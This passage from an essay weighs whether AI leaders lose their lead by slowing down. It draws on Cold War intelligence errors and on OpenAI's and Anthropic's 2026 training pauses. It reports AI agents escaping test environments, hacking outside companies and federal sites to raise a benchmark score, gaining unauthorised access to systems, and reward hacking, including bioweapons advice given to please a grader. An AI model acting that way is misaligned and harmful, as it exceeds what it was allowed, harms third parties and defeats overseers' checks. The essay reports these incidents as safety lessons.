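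*Are you really in a race?* suggests that fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. This estimate is a guess about a world in which nobody hurried, though Britain and the Soviet Union were also interested in the bomb.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), 15 months before the United States did. That November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, according to Ellsberg, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

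The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), but it did not go on to build many. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States learned this mainly from its spy satellites, which began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960. Ellsberg remembered the 1961 intelligence estimate as exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which would still have left the United States ahead.

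Here too, better information did not end the build-up. The United States had more than a thousand ICBMs by the late 1960s.

The American government also had to decide whether to tell the other side what it knew. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made a speech that let Moscow know Washington no longer believed in the gap. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. *Are you really in a race?* presents the test as a response and the humiliation as a possible contributor to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. A bomb of that size takes longer than nine days to prepare, so the speech can't have been the main reason for the test. But a leader that publicly exposes a rival's bluff may still give the rival a reason to catch up.

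A similar scare had come a few years earlier, between 1954 and 1957, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4s, the bomber that caused most of the alarm, and it built 93 in all.

### When a rival was closer than expected

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. Some officials had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade or more. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date at mid-1953 and the earliest possible at mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

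The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and expected a lead of about eight years over the Soviet Union, but the lead lasted only four. Spying inside the Manhattan Project was responsible for much of the difference. If Washington had planned to spend six years negotiating international control of nuclear weapons before building more, its lead would have ended two years before the negotiations did. An AI leader that can't protect its models from theft could overestimate its lead for the same reason.

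The 1949 Soviet test still provides little evidence about what a leader loses by slowing down, because the United States had not slowed its nuclear programme to make use of its lead. The country responded to the test by speeding up, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, but Soviet leaders believed that America was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat. Partly for that reason, they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had openly done what advocates of slowing ask of a leader, but Soviet leaders did not believe that it had stopped.

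### How far the comparison with AI goes

The essay was meant as a warning about AI. Its author feared that people worried about AI safety would come to believe that a dangerous rival might reach human-level AI first, and would support a sprint that later proved unnecessary. RAND's analysts were strikingly similar to these people in some ways. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on secret studies during his first summer there, and he described his colleagues as driven men who felt that they were working to save the world. He and another young analyst did not join the pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. People who feel this way may find it hard to believe that their rival isn't racing.

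But the cases cannot show how often such fears are false, because the author looked for races that rested on a mistake. The essay acknowledges other races, including the naval competition before the First World War, in which intelligence about the other side may have been correct. Soviet scientists who raced to build a bomb after 1945 were right that they were behind. A fair estimate would need a list of arms races chosen without regard to how they turned out.

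The mistakes were also larger than those an AI leader is likely to make about a known competitor. American analysts expected hundreds of missiles when there were only a few. In contrast, most estimates of China's lag in 2026 fall between zero and nine months, and anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. American companies know that they are racing one another. The closest parallel to the German bomb is the fear of a secret Chinese programme to build superintelligence, which outsiders know very little about.

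Satellites eventually showed how many missiles the Soviets had, because launch sites are large and don't move. An AI leader has no comparable way to count its rival's unreleased models. Racing may also be more dangerous with AI than it was with missiles, because an AI system could cause a catastrophe while its developer is still testing it, whereas missiles do most of their harm if somebody decides to fire them.

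### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for safety in 2026, so their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether a leader that does so will lose its lead.

| Company and period | What it delayed | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its Mythos-class models | About four months | Safeguards against cyberattacks were not ready |
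| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Faulty tasks rewarded cheating |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Its agents had broken into other companies' systems |
| Anthropic, around August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems |
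| OpenAI, September and October | Training of its most capable models | About four weeks | Its agents had again acted in unexpected ways online |
| Anthropic, November to January | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and, as Axios reported, hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's fullest account of its response. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its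 monitoring. By 7 August, it had also concluded that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks, which gave it another reason for caution.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August under new security rules. The company said the work had caused great cost and delay, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

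In summer 2026, Anthropic paused training only in its higher-risk environments (sets of simulated tasks on which models practise), according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Press coverage suggested a broader pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

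OpenAI paused training again in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites during the summer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the pause to a more recent incident, in which a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. Training had resumed by 24 October, and OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

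### The four months before Mythos

The longest delay on the list was in releasing a model that Anthropic had already built. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Dario Amodei's statement that the company first had its Mythos-class models in February and did not release one generally until June. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them.

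The dates are broadly correct. Goldman (2026) puts the first general release on 9 June. Anthropic says in its account of its safety work that it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview in February after signs of cheating, so the model was still in training for at least part of that month. The wait was therefore about four months if the model was ready early in February, and a little over three if it was ready at the end of the month.

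Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." But a company that holds back a release can still use the model to build the next one, so its development need not slow. In August Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of Mythos 5 and of a stronger model that it did not plan to release. Anthropic lost revenue and part of its public lead over the four months, but not necessarily any of its actual lead in development.

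They also show how much those two leads can differ. In early October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. China had taken about four months to catch up in this one skill if counted from the June release, or about eight if counted from February. The real lead was eight months minus the time GLM-5.3 had existed before its own release.

### Whether either company was overtaken

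Neither company fell out of the leading group after the summer pauses. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten both companies' best public models on some benchmarks. OpenAI released Astra in early September, within two weeks of restarting its large training run, and described Astra as a big advance on its previous model in cybersecurity. Later that month critics still described Anthropic as winning the race. In October and November, estimates of China's lag ranged from two to nine months, so Chinese developers do not seem to have passed either company.

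This is weak evidence that slowing is safe, because almost nobody would have predicted a different result. A pause of two weeks, or several weeks in part of a company's training, is shorter than most estimates of the leads involved. In the earlier example with invented numbers, even a month's delay left the leader in front 19 times out of 20.

The setback from a pause may also appear later. OpenAI held back a large run meant for future versions of Astra, so the September release could not show the effect of that delay. By the time the later versions came out, many other things had changed. The leader among American companies changes every few months, so one change between August and November would have been normal without any pauses. A public ranking would also miss any ground lost among unreleased models.

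Both leaders also slowed at nearly the same time, which protected each from the other. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the slowdown to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. Google, the most obvious company to take advantage, had recently fallen behind again. Siegler also mentioned less flattering explanations for the slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to limit spending before going public.

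The companies had not agreed on the timing of their pauses, and their public statements pointed in opposite directions. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Four days later OpenAI announced its own pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) presented this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic disclosed only on 31 August that it had also stopped part of its training. This was compatible with its earlier statement, because pausing some tasks is different from pausing a model. But anyone at OpenAI who relied on public information in mid-August would have thought Anthropic was racing harder than it was. Anthropic had also kept its month-long freeze in April secret until 31 August. A rival has no reason to slow down in response to restraint it can't see, as the Soviet Union's reaction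 to an announced but unverified American halt also suggests.

### What the companies did with the time

The pauses are some evidence that even a short delay can be useful. During its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments. Some were broken, and others let a model earn rewards without doing the task. Anthropic resumed using them only after fixing them.

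To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and to satisfy a grader it would give advice on building biological weapons. None of the company's public models misbehaved as badly. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but they are good evidence that a month spent repairing training tasks can remove a real danger.

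OpenAI reported a large improvement too. It gave its models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Its previous model, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects as well as recent work, so the two-week pause can explain only part of the difference.

Neither company solved the problem. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems after the April repairs, and OpenAI had to stop again a month after restarting its large run. Supporters of a short delay should expect roughly this result, since they claim only that the first weeks of work remove some of the risk.

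### A delay without an accident

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November comes closest to the choice facing a leader that is unsure of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

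Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic is giving up half of its lead if it is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, and may lose first place if it is one month ahead.

Anthropic's policy probably did not require this decision. Its promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and Amodei's description of the race suggests it has no such evidence. The decision is therefore evidence against the view that Anthropic will delay only when its rules require it to. It also conflicts with the strictest version of the case for racing, in which a leader keeps going until it is certain of its lead.

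Anthropic is still willing to do much less alone than with others. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days by itself.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market open after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to ruin the company, although Amodei announced other measures at the same time, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which would affect its revenue sooner than the delay would.

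Outsiders cannot yet tell how much Anthropic is giving up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for slowdowns that are predictable and that others can verify. Without verification, OpenAI and Google have to guess whether Anthropic has slowed down, and if either guesses wrong, it may race against a company that has stopped.
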